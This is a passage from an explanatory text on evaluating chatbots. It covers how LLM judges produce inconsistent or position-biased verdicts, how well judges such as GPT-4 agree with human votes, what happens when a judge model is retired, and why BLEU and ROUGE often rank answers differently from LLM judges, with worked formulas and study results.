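
Each chatbot ranks first with one baseline and last with another. A round robin needs no baseline, and it ranks X first with an average win rate of 57.5%, followed by Z with 47.5% and Y with 45%. But it doesn't remove the cycle. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that X beats Z 57% of the time, although Z won 55 of their 100 comparisons.

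Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens when GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judge answers to the AlpacaEval questions. They showed each judge every pair of answers twice in each order, averaged its probabilities, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

For four trios of models, they counted every question on which the three verdicts were inconsistent with one another. The count included cases with ties, such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. They also repeated the count without a tie zone, and almost all the inconsistencies left were true cycles.

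| Trio | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie zone | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

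True cycles are rare. GPT-4 Turbo produced one on at most 3% of the questions, while a judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would produce one on a quarter of them. The cases with ties aren't necessarily mistakes. Someone may be unable to tell 10 grams of sugar from 11, or 11 from 12, but still notice the difference between 10 and 12.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is less coherent than GPT-4 Turbo, but this result depends on counting ties. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured one position so strongly that its scores for the two answer orders usually averaged about 0.5, which counted as a tie. When scores near 0.5 were not treated as ties, it had about as few cycles as GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suspect that other biases then decided its verdicts consistently, such as a preference for longer answers, which would never produce a cycle if the judge always followed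 it.

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's incoherent verdicts involved position bias. In the closest trio, 67 of the 68 questions with incoherent verdicts had at least one verdict that depended on the order of the answers. Asking for an explanation before the verdict raised the number of questions without this order effect from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with incoherent verdicts from 68 to 153, possibly because explanations make a judge more certain, so conflicting verdicts from the two orders average out to an exact tie more often.

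Over all the questions, the 20 models in the study formed no cycle, though one appeared when the researchers used a single verdict per question, with the answers in random order. But the ranking still changed with the baseline, because the sizes of the win rates can be inconsistent even without a cycle. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so they should do equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but the judge gave GPT-4o a win rate of 68% against it and GPT-4 Turbo 72%.

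Only 20% of the models kept the same position under all 20 possible baselines. On average, 61% kept the same position between any two baselines. These percentages overstate how unstable the rankings are, because a single model that moves from third to ninth place also shifts the six it passes.

A round robin brought the ranking slightly closer to the human one from Chatbot Arena. The rank correlations imply that the AlpacaEval ranking put 35 of the 190 pairs of models in the opposite order from people, and the round robin put 30. Correcting for answer length helped more, reducing these counts to 17 and 13. Since every pair of models was compared on the same questions, the round robin's gain came from using more opponents, not from the Bradley-Terry formula.

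Extra opponents require more comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller tournament called SWIM. It first pairs a new chatbot with a random opponent. After each match, the program updates the strengths and picks the remaining opponent closest in strength to the newcomer. A newcomer to a leaderboard of 20 needs 5 opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings matched people's about as well as those from the full round robin.

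Much higher figures for incoherence come from different ways of counting. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, also on AlpacaEval questions. They draw an arrow between two answers for every win, or arrows in both directions for a tie or an order conflict, and count all the answers that lie on a loop of arrows. A few ties can put most of the answers to a question on a loop. The 68% can't be compared with Xu and colleagues' figure because it is a share of answers, while theirs is a share of questions.

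Yu and colleagues also removed the verdicts responsible for the loops from a small judge's training data. The small judge's own figure fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

If removing so much incoherence barely improves agreement, perhaps most of it occurs where it does little harm. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make this argument in a study from September 2026. In the Bradley-Terry model,

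ln P(*i* beats *j*) − ln P(*j* beats *i*) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

so a reversed verdict contradicts the model by exactly the gap in strength. In the example above, that is 0.36 for X and Y but 1.16 for X and Z. A judge that changes its mind about two nearly equal answers is producing noise that mostly cancels out over many comparisons. If it gets an easy pair wrong, it may be looking for the wrong qualities.

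In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more mistakes a judge made on distant pairs, the worse its ranking of the chatbots.

They then tested six small judges on 200 reading passages, which teachers had compared for difficulty, and 200 school essays with human marks. They used these texts instead of ranking chatbots because they needed a human rating for each text. The table shows swap consistency on the reading passages and how well each judge's ranking correlated with the teachers'.

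| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, so it would fail any ordinary test of position bias. Yet its ranking was almost as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. When Gemma-3-4B's two verdicts conflicted, it had always picked the passage shown first, so those pairs became ties and favoured neither passage. The consistent verdicts were enough for a decent ranking.

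Across both sets of texts, consistency on the most distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs. Incoherence among trios had a correlation of −0.61, and nearly all of the incoherence involved ties. Only the 0.90 correlation was statistically significant. But each correlation rests on 12 data points from six judges, so the 0.56 may still reflect a real relationship that the study was too small to confirm.

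The advice to look at distant pairs is harder to apply to chatbots. A developer needs a trusted ranking to know which pairs are distant. The leading chatbots on a leaderboard may also be close together, and then the close pairs are the ones that matter. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to become more important as judges improve.

Incoherence can still help decide how far to trust each of several judges. In Qian, Sun and colleagues' *Who can we trust?* (2026), each judge *k* gets its own divisor σₖ in the Bradley-Terry formula:

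P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/σₖ)

A large σₖ means that the judge's probabilities respond weakly to differences in strength. The program estimates the strengths and divisors together, without human labels. Among eight small open models that judged summaries, those with smaller divisors had fewer cycles and tended to rank summaries more as people did, with a correlation of 0.72. Brocai and Becker found a link about as strong and considered it too weak for choosing a judge.

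A weak signal may be enough for combining judges, but the benefit was small. Using the divisors raised the correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505. Qian and colleagues warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they will look consistent and the method will treat them as reliable.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The most quoted argument for LLM judges is that GPT-4 agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues, who made this argument, calculated agreement in two ways. The first uses only cases in which both sides picked a winner. The second also includes ties, and counts a judge's conflicting verdicts as ties.

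| Who is compared | Winners only | Votes | Ties and conflicts included | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, first turn: GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 859 | 66% | 1,343 |
| MT-bench, first turn: two people | 81% | 479 | 63% | 721 |
| MT-bench, second turn: GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 864 | 66% | 1,325 |
| MT-bench, second turn: two people | 82% | 474 | 67% | 707 |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and a visitor | 87% | 1,944 | 64% | 3,066 |
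| Chatbot Arena: Claude and a visitor | 84% | 1,475 | 53% | 3,062 |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-3.5 and a visitor | 83% | 1,567 | 54% | 3,061 |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first column of percentages and 33% in the second. The well-known comparison, in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, leaves out more than a third of the votes used to measure GPT-4. GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of those 484 votes. When all votes are included, GPT-4's agreement with people is still three points higher than people's agreement with each other in the first turn, but one point lower in the second.

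Leaving out conflicts, where a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, inflates the scores of unreliable judges most. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 scores 83% and GPT-4 scores 87% without them, but GPT-3.5 changed its verdict much more often. Counting the conflicts widens the gap from 4 points to 10.

GPT-4 judged answers almost as well when it scored them separately as when it compared them. When Zheng and colleagues turned its separate scores into winners and ties, its first-turn agreement with people was also 85% on votes with a winner. Agreement fell to 60% when ties were included, because equal scores are common.

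The comparison with people is also slightly unfair to them. Suppose three people vote on two answers, two for A and one for B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%. Its figure is higher only because it sides with the majority, even if its judgments are no better than theirs.

Zheng and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the majority's verdict matches an individual person's. This rate is the ceiling for any judge on the same votes, because the majority's verdict is by definition the one most people gave. In the first turn, the ceiling was 90% for votes with a winner, and GPT-4 came fairly close at 85%. With ties included, the ceiling was 81% and GPT-4 reached 66%. Both ceilings are rough because about 3,000 votes covered 2,400 combinations of question, turn and chatbot pair, so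 few of the majorities can have been large.

Raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its explanation on the voting page and judged whether it was reasonable. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. The explanations may have included points the raters had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone to accept a wrong verdict.

### Why the choice of chatbots matters

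GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Some of this rise would occur even if the judge knew nothing about the individual answers. Suppose people prefer chatbot X on a share *p* of questions and the judge does on a share *q*, independently of each other. They agree when both pick X or both pick its opponent:

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

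Agreement is 50% if both shares are 50%, 82% if both are 90%, and 96% if both are 98%. A judge that always picked the better-known company's chatbot could therefore reach very high agreement on easy pairs.

The 2023 figures come from a set of chatbots that ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which could barely hold a conversation. With the same judge, the percentage would have been lower for a leaderboard of chatbots that were nearly equal in quality.

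### Five judges and 4,000 votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, November 2026) compared nine chatbots that were much closer in quality, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The study had five judges repeat 4,000 comparisons that visitors to Chatbot Arena had voted on between April and July 2025, each in both orders. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, Han and Kim registered their hypotheses. They predicted that judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the chatbots much as people did.

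They measured agreement on individual votes with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5's κ of 0.217, for example, corresponds to observed agreement of about 56%, where chance would give about 43%.

For the rankings they used Kendall's tau:

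τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.667 means that 30 pairs are in the same order as in the human ranking and 6 are reversed.

| Judge | κ | τ | Pairs reversed | Agreement when the judge picks a winner (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | 69% |
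| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | 54% |

The median κ was 0.217 and the median τ was 0.667. Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, so the rankings were less stable than they expected. A majority vote of all five judges reached 0.778 and did worse than the two best judges alone.

The last column makes the results easier to compare with those from 2023. It is calculated here from κ and each judge's share of ties, assuming that votes and verdicts divide evenly between the left and right answers. The newer judges all fall well below GPT-4's 87% on Chatbot Arena, the closest equivalent because it also comes from single votes by visitors and leaves out ties.

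This doesn't mean that judges have become worse. For 10 of the 33 pairs of chatbots in the sample, people preferred the better chatbot less than 60% of the time, so a judge that always picked it would agree with them less than 60% of the time. The questions, languages and prompts also differed, and more than a third of the comparisons weren't in English. A fair test would run GPT-4 on the same 4,000 comparisons, or the new judges on the old ones.

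Visitors' votes are also noisy. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena's team in which 12 judges looked at 1,460 votes from 2026. Even when all 12 picked the same answer, the visitor had picked it only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or the visitor may have voted carelessly, and one vote per question isn't enough to tell which.

Random disagreement needn't spoil a ranking. If people prefer X to Y 60% of the time and a judge randomly reverses 35% of their votes, X still wins

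0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

of the judge's verdicts. The right chatbot is still ahead, although with about 120 comparisons per pair the margin of error is about 9 points. Han and Kim found that random mistakes alone could explain each judge's τ. With only nine chatbots, τ is a blunt measure.

Their other results show that the judges' mistakes weren't all random. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite each favoured chatbots from their own company more than people did. Haiku did the opposite. GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's chatbots over OpenAI's. People ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine chatbots, but the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

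Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove such preferences. Of the 23 pairs of chatbots where people had a clear favourite, GPT-6 Luna failed to identify it reliably in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to identify it reliably in 22 pairs. People's own votes were noisier, and eight pairs took 50 or more votes.

Many developers who have no human votes check a result with a judge from another company. This helped reveal the errors of GPT-6 Luna, which picked the wrong favourite on 7 of the 14 pairs where it reached a clear result. When another judge had to agree with Luna, 7 of 8 results were right, but the other 15 of the 23 pairs had no result. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from checking each other, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one.

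The study has some weaknesses. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor results, and the benefit of a second judge depends on that model. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some of the results. Agreement with visitors doesn't show that a judge is right, and Opus and Sonnet may have agreed with them less because they gave more weight to accuracy than to presentation.

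### When the judge is retired

Nobody can run that fair test on GPT-4, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model. The shutdown dates come from two versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the later one from 18 November 2026.

| Model | Shutdown |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, version of March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, version of June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, last version | 23 October 2026 |
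| GPT-4o, first version | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, later versions, and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 |

The November version no longer lists the original GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo among the models awaiting shutdown. Developers can still call the later GPT-4o versions and GPT-4.1 until mid-January. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date, but most researchers can't count on that.

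Old scores remain a valid record of the old judge's preferences, but nobody can add new ones. On MT-bench, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5 an average of 7.94 and itself 8.99. A chatbot that gets 8.5 from a newer judge doesn't necessarily rank between them, because the newer judge may be stricter. Pairwise verdicts have the same problem, since the five judges in Han and Kim's study produced very different rankings from the same answers.

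The best remedy is to keep the chatbots' answers and have the new judge assess them all again. This is usually affordable. Han and Kim spent about $157 on all their judging, which included 50,000 verdicts on the main sample. A retired chatbot can still be the baseline, because the judge needs only its saved answers.

A developer should also run both judges on the same pairs while the old one is still available, and check some of the disagreements against human votes. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Luna, with its reasoning off, agreed least with people of the judges in Han and Kim's study. It may be a good substitute for other work, but a team that only changed the model's name in its program could end up with a different leaderboard.

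Open models avoid forced retirement, since a team can keep its own copy of the judge for as long as it likes.

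## What BLEU and ROUGE measure, and why the judge disagrees

BLEU and ROUGE are formulas, so they can't go out of service as GPT-4 did. The same answer and reference will get the same score in ten years, as long as the software splits the text into words in the same way. Both metrics also cost almost nothing to run. But they use only the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and no knowledge of the subject, so they often rank answers differently from an LLM judge.

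### BLEU

Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002 as a test for machine translation. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because they wanted a stand-in for human judges, who were too slow and expensive to consult after every change to a system. BLEU compares the system's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text.

An n-gram is a run of *n* words. For each *n*, BLEU calculates a precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

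*p*ₙ = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the answer

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. If the reference mentions Canberra once, clipping lowers the one-word precision of the answer "Canberra Canberra Canberra" from 3/3 to 1/3.

The usual version of BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for one to four words and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

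BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

If the answer has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is

BP = 1 if *c* ≥ *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* < *r*

BLEU needs its brevity penalty because a one-word answer can easily have perfect precision. The geometric mean also lowers the scores of short texts, since a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero. This rarely matters in translation, where researchers add up matches over a whole test set before calculating the precisions, but it matters much more when someone scores one short answer.

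### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries. A summary should cover the important content, so ROUGE-N divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference instead of the answer:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

This is a recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives a recall *R*, and dividing it by the length of the answer gives a precision *P*. The score combines the two, usually as

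F = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Many programs now report this F value for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as well. Two studies can therefore both report "ROUGE" and mean different calculations.

### A false answer with a high score

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One chatbot wrongly replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and another correctly replies "It is Canberra". To keep the arithmetic short, the BLEU score in this example counts only single words and two-word sequences.

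| Step | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | "It is Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| One-word precision | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Two-word precision | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Geometric mean | √(5/6 × 4/5) = 0.82 | √(2/3 × 1/2) = 0.58 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | e^(1 − 6/3) = 0.37 |
| **BLEU** | 1 × 0.82 = **0.82** | 0.37 × 0.58 = **0.21** |
| **ROUGE-1 recall** | 5/6 = **0.83** | 2/6 = **0.33** |
| ROUGE-L (F) | 0.83 | 0.44 |

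The false answer scores much higher than the true one on every measure. With the usual four-word BLEU, it would get 0.76, while the true answer would get 0 because the only three-word sequence in "It is Canberra" doesn't occur in the reference.

A judge that knows the capital of Australia, or has the reference in its prompt, would reverse this ranking. The false answer gets credit for every word in the reference except the one the user asked for, because the other words only repeat the question.

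### How closely the two agree in practice

Real answers are usually longer than this, and the scores agree better on some texts than on others. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer questions on German law. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer separately out of 100, using a detailed rubric. Its prompt included the expert's reference solution that BLEU and ROUGE also used.

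The table shows how well the overlap scores correlated with the judge's scores.

| Questions | Answers scored | ROUGE and judge | BLEU and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 new exam cases | 180 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 581 published exam cases | 6,959 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 531 short questions | 6,365 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

ROUGE could account for about half of the variation in the judge's scores on the new exam cases (0.69² = 0.48), but only about 6% on the short questions.

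German law students learn to write exam solutions in a fixed pattern, stating the rule, defining its terms, applying it to the facts and drawing the conclusion. Nagl and colleagues think the overlap metrics do well on exam cases because good solutions share this pattern and cite the same statutes as the reference.

The short questions ask for a yes or no with a brief reason. The judge's rubric gives 40 of the 100 points for the right result and heavily limits the total when the yes or no is wrong. Many of these questions therefore resemble the Canberra example, which is probably one reason for the low correlation.

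The judge had read the reference, so it might have rewarded answers for sounding like it. Nagl and colleagues tested this by comparing the overlap scores with marks from people who didn't know who or what had written each solution. Across 45 solutions, people also tended to give higher marks to solutions with more overlap, with correlations of 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.70 for BLEU. The difference between the judge's mark and the human mark (judge minus human) tended to be lower for solutions with more overlap, with correlations of −0.44 for ROUGE and −0.54 for BLEU. Nagl and colleagues conclude that the judge has no bias towards wording like the reference's.

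That conclusion is uncertain. If a judge uses a narrower range of marks than people do, it will mark good solutions too low and bad ones too high. Good solutions also overlap more with the reference here, so the correlation would be negative even if the judge slightly favored the reference's wording.

### Small errors and paraphrases

Overlap metrics give every word the same weight, even though one word can decide whether an answer is right. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, not Canberra" contains all six of its words and has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1. Its BLEU-2 score is 0.65, about three times that of the correct answer "It is Canberra".

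Paraphrase causes the opposite mistake, a low score for a good answer. METEOR, a later overlap metric, also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, but that doesn't help when a sentence makes the same point in an entirely different way.

*Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies reverse engineering, where a useful answer often shares few words with the reference. Reverse engineers work out what a program does from its compiled version alone. Software can turn the machine code back into rough C-like code, but the original names and comments are missing. Language models then suggest a name for each function, summarise what it does, or rewrite the code to make it more readable. If a function was originally named `handle_options` and a model suggests `parse_arguments`, the two names share no words, although either might help an analyst.

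Three experts rated 1,233 of these outputs from 1 to 5. Nine LLM judges also rated them without seeing a reference, while BLEU and ROUGE-L compared the outputs with references taken from the original source code. The table gives the rank correlation of each method with the experts' scores.

| Method | Function names | Summaries | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
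| Average of nine judges | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The judges' lead over ROUGE-L was largest on summaries, which can say the same thing in the most ways, and smallest on function names, which are only a few words long.

The table slightly overstates how well the judges match the experts, because Shang and colleagues tried nine combinations of prompt and randomness setting for each model and reported the one that matched best. The judges' advantage doesn't depend on that choice. Averaged over all 81 set-ups and the three tasks, their correlation was 0.54 on Kendall's tau, a stricter measure, compared with 0.28 for BLEU and 0.36 for ROUGE-L.

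### Length

BLEU penalises an answer that is shorter than the reference, and every extra word that doesn't match lowers the answer's precision. Adding text to an answer can raise its ROUGE recall but never lower it, which is why the answer about Sydney and Canberra could get full marks. A version of ROUGE that also counts precision can penalise an answer for being too short or too long.

Both effects seem to occur in Nagl and colleagues' results. On the published exam cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote about 700 words per solution and Qwen3.5-122B about 1,300. The judge gave them almost the same average score, 44.6 and 44.2, but Flash-Lite scored lower on both ROUGE (0.108 compared with 0.131) and BLEU (0.004 compared with 0.018).

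On the short questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, averaging 167 words. It had the lowest ROUGE score of the 12 models and the third-highest score from the judge. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the models differ in other ways too. Nagl and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for length, overlap still predicted people's marks, though less strongly.

LLM judges can prefer long answers, as some of the judges described earlier did. Whether length makes a judge agree more or less with ROUGE therefore depends on both the judge and the version of ROUGE.

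### One reference, or a poor one

BLEU allows several references for the same text. An n-gram counts as a match if any reference contains it, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the answer. Adding "It is Canberra" as a second reference would raise the true answer's BLEU from 0.21 to 1 and leave the Sydney answer's at 0.82, so the true answer would score higher.

This works for a question with a handful of acceptable answers, but no list of references could cover every good answer to MT-bench's request for a travel post about Hawaii. If the only reference post described a volcano and a hula lesson, a good post about surfing and local food would score badly because it described a different trip. A judge without a reference would have no reason to penalize that difference.

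A judge that sees the reference may agree more with ROUGE, as human annotators do. According to *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, ROUGE matches human scores well when annotators grade summaries by comparing them with a reference, because they are then scoring similarity to the reference. On two other datasets, SummEval and NewsRoom, people scored the summaries without comparing them with a reference. ROUGE-1's average rank correlation with the human scores on SummEval was only 0.18.

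The reference can also be bad. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that earlier studies had underestimated how well people can summarise because they relied on low-quality reference summaries. If a reference omits the main event of a news story, a summary that includes the event gains nothing in ROUGE and may lose precision. A judge that reads the article can notice the event.

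Shang and colleagues describe a similar problem with software. Few functions have a usable comment from their developer, and those comments vary a lot in quality. Even the original source code is an imperfect reference, because the compiler may rearrange the program so much that the source no longer matches what an analyst sees.

### Faults in the judge

The disagreement can also come from errors by the judge. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes marked summaries down for reasons unrelated to the criterion it was scoring. A summary that repeats the reference almost word for word could then get a high BLEU score and a low score from the judge. Judges may also prefer text written by language models, which would make their scores differ from any metric based on a human reference.

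Shang and colleagues examined where the judges went wrong, though they compared them with experts rather than with BLEU. They counted an output as hard if the experts' score and the judges' average differed by at least two points on the five-point scale. Of the 1,233 outputs, 149 (12%) were hard: 70 function names, 61 pieces of rewritten code and only 18 summaries.

They then read 100 of the hard cases. The most common problem, in 34 of them, was code with no helpful clues, such as an error message or a call to a known library, so the judges had to guess what the function did. In another 14, the judges needed information from elsewhere in the program, such as which other functions used this one. The experts could look at the original source code, which the judges didn't have.

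In these cases BLEU and ROUGE have an advantage, since their reference comes from the source code. ROUGE-L doesn't measure what a function does, but if the reference is the function's original name, a matching word is still good evidence that a suggested name is right. A judge that has to guess can do worse than a simple count of matching text. On function names, the small model Phi-4 had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the experts, below the 0.60 of ChrF++, a metric that counts short runs of letters.

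In 12 of the 100 cases, the judges rewarded outputs that read well but that the code didn't support. Shang and colleagues call this the "fluency trap" and tested it further on outputs that the experts had scored 1 or 2. Across all such outputs, 46.7% of the judges' scores were above 3. For 100 that looked fluent, the share was 59.0%, and most of the excess came from plausible function names.

They describe the bias as slight and acceptable. The effect of fluency is modest, but the 46.7% is a bigger concern because it means the judges were often too generous to bad outputs even without that effect.

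Shang and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-Coder judged their own outputs differently, because each model's scores correlated about equally well with the experts' on its own outputs and on those of others. This test can miss favouritism, because if a judge added a point to the score of everything it had written, the correlation within its own outputs would stay the same.

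### Single answers and whole systems

How well an overlap metric agrees with a judge also depends on whether the researcher correlates the two scores for each answer or averages each chatbot's scores first. Correlation across individual answers is relevant to someone who wants to pick the better of two answers, while correlation across chatbot averages is relevant to someone who wants a leaderboard.

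Averages usually agree better because some mistakes cancel out. A good paraphrase might lower a chatbot's score on one question, but if the other chatbots paraphrase just as often, they all lose about the same amount over a few hundred questions.

*SummEval*, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human scores, shows how large the difference can be. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) calculated the rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human scores among the summaries of each article, across all the summaries pooled together, and between the systems' averages.

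| Criterion | Summaries of one article | All summaries pooled | System averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Consistency | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Fluency | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Relevance | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Using the same summaries and human scores, a critic of ROUGE could cite a correlation of 0.18 and a defender could cite 0.68. ROUGE measures only shared words, but it ranked the systems fairly well for factual consistency and fluency, presumably because systems that did better on one measure tended to do better on the others.

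In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) argued that overlap metrics match human judgments poorly, especially on tasks that call for creativity and variety. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval reached a rank correlation of 0.514 with human judgments on summarisation, far above the 0.18 or 0.19 that ROUGE-1 reached on individual summaries. Comparing 0.514 with the 0.68 for system averages would be unfair.

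Even a correlation over single answers can partly reflect obvious differences between good and bad systems. Shen and colleagues removed these differences by calculating the correlation for one system at a time. Across the four criteria, GPT-4's rank correlation with the experts ranged from 0.41 to 0.45 on the 100 summaries from one system and from 0.29 to 0.46 on those from another. For the system whose summaries all got full marks for consistency from GPT-4, the correlation on that criterion couldn't be calculated because the scores never varied.

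Nagl and colleagues' law questions show that averaging doesn't always help. For the new exam cases, they report the rank correlation across the 12 models between the average judge score and the average BLEU or ROUGE score. The other figures in this table are calculated from their published averages.

| Questions | ROUGE and judge, over models | BLEU and judge, over models |
|---|---|---|
| New exam cases | 0.88 | 0.69 |
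| Published exam cases | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Short questions | −0.09 | 0.53 |

The ROUGE and judge rankings were similar on the exam cases but unrelated on the short questions. On the short questions, Llama 4 came first on ROUGE and ninth with the judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last on ROUGE and third with the judge. The models' average ROUGE scores ranged only from 0.147 to 0.175, so small differences in style or length could change the order. BLEU's ranking was closer to the judge's, but its averages were even closer together, and with only 12 models, neither metric's agreement with the judge can be measured precisely.

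Averaging fails when one system differs from the others in the same way on every question. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) reported the best-known case, which predates LLM judges. People clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those from the best earlier models, although GPT-3's scored about 7 points lower (out of 100) on ROUGE-L. Researchers at the time already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but many thought that a gap of 5 points or more reflected what people preferred.

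The earlier models were trained on news articles paired with reference summaries, so they learned to write like the references. GPT-3 worked from a prompt and wrote in a different style from the references. It therefore lost points consistently across articles, and a larger test set would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

The reference's wording can't be the whole explanation, because several newer metrics that needed no reference also failed to score the better summaries higher. Some checked whether a summary contained the answers to questions about the article, and others used models trained to detect factual errors. Researchers had developed these metrics when most summaries came from models trained for the task, and the metrics didn't work well on summaries from a prompted model.

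## Who is right when the judge and the overlap metric disagree

A disagreement between the judge and an overlap metric shows only that at least one of them is wrong. ROUGE can be wrong, since people preferred GPT-3's summaries to others with higher ROUGE scores, but that doesn't mean the judge is right whenever the two disagree. To find out which is wrong, a researcher needs outside evidence, such as votes from people who compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the question has a right answer, checking for it is better, because voters can miss a mistake in a fluent text.

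### BLEU against human votes

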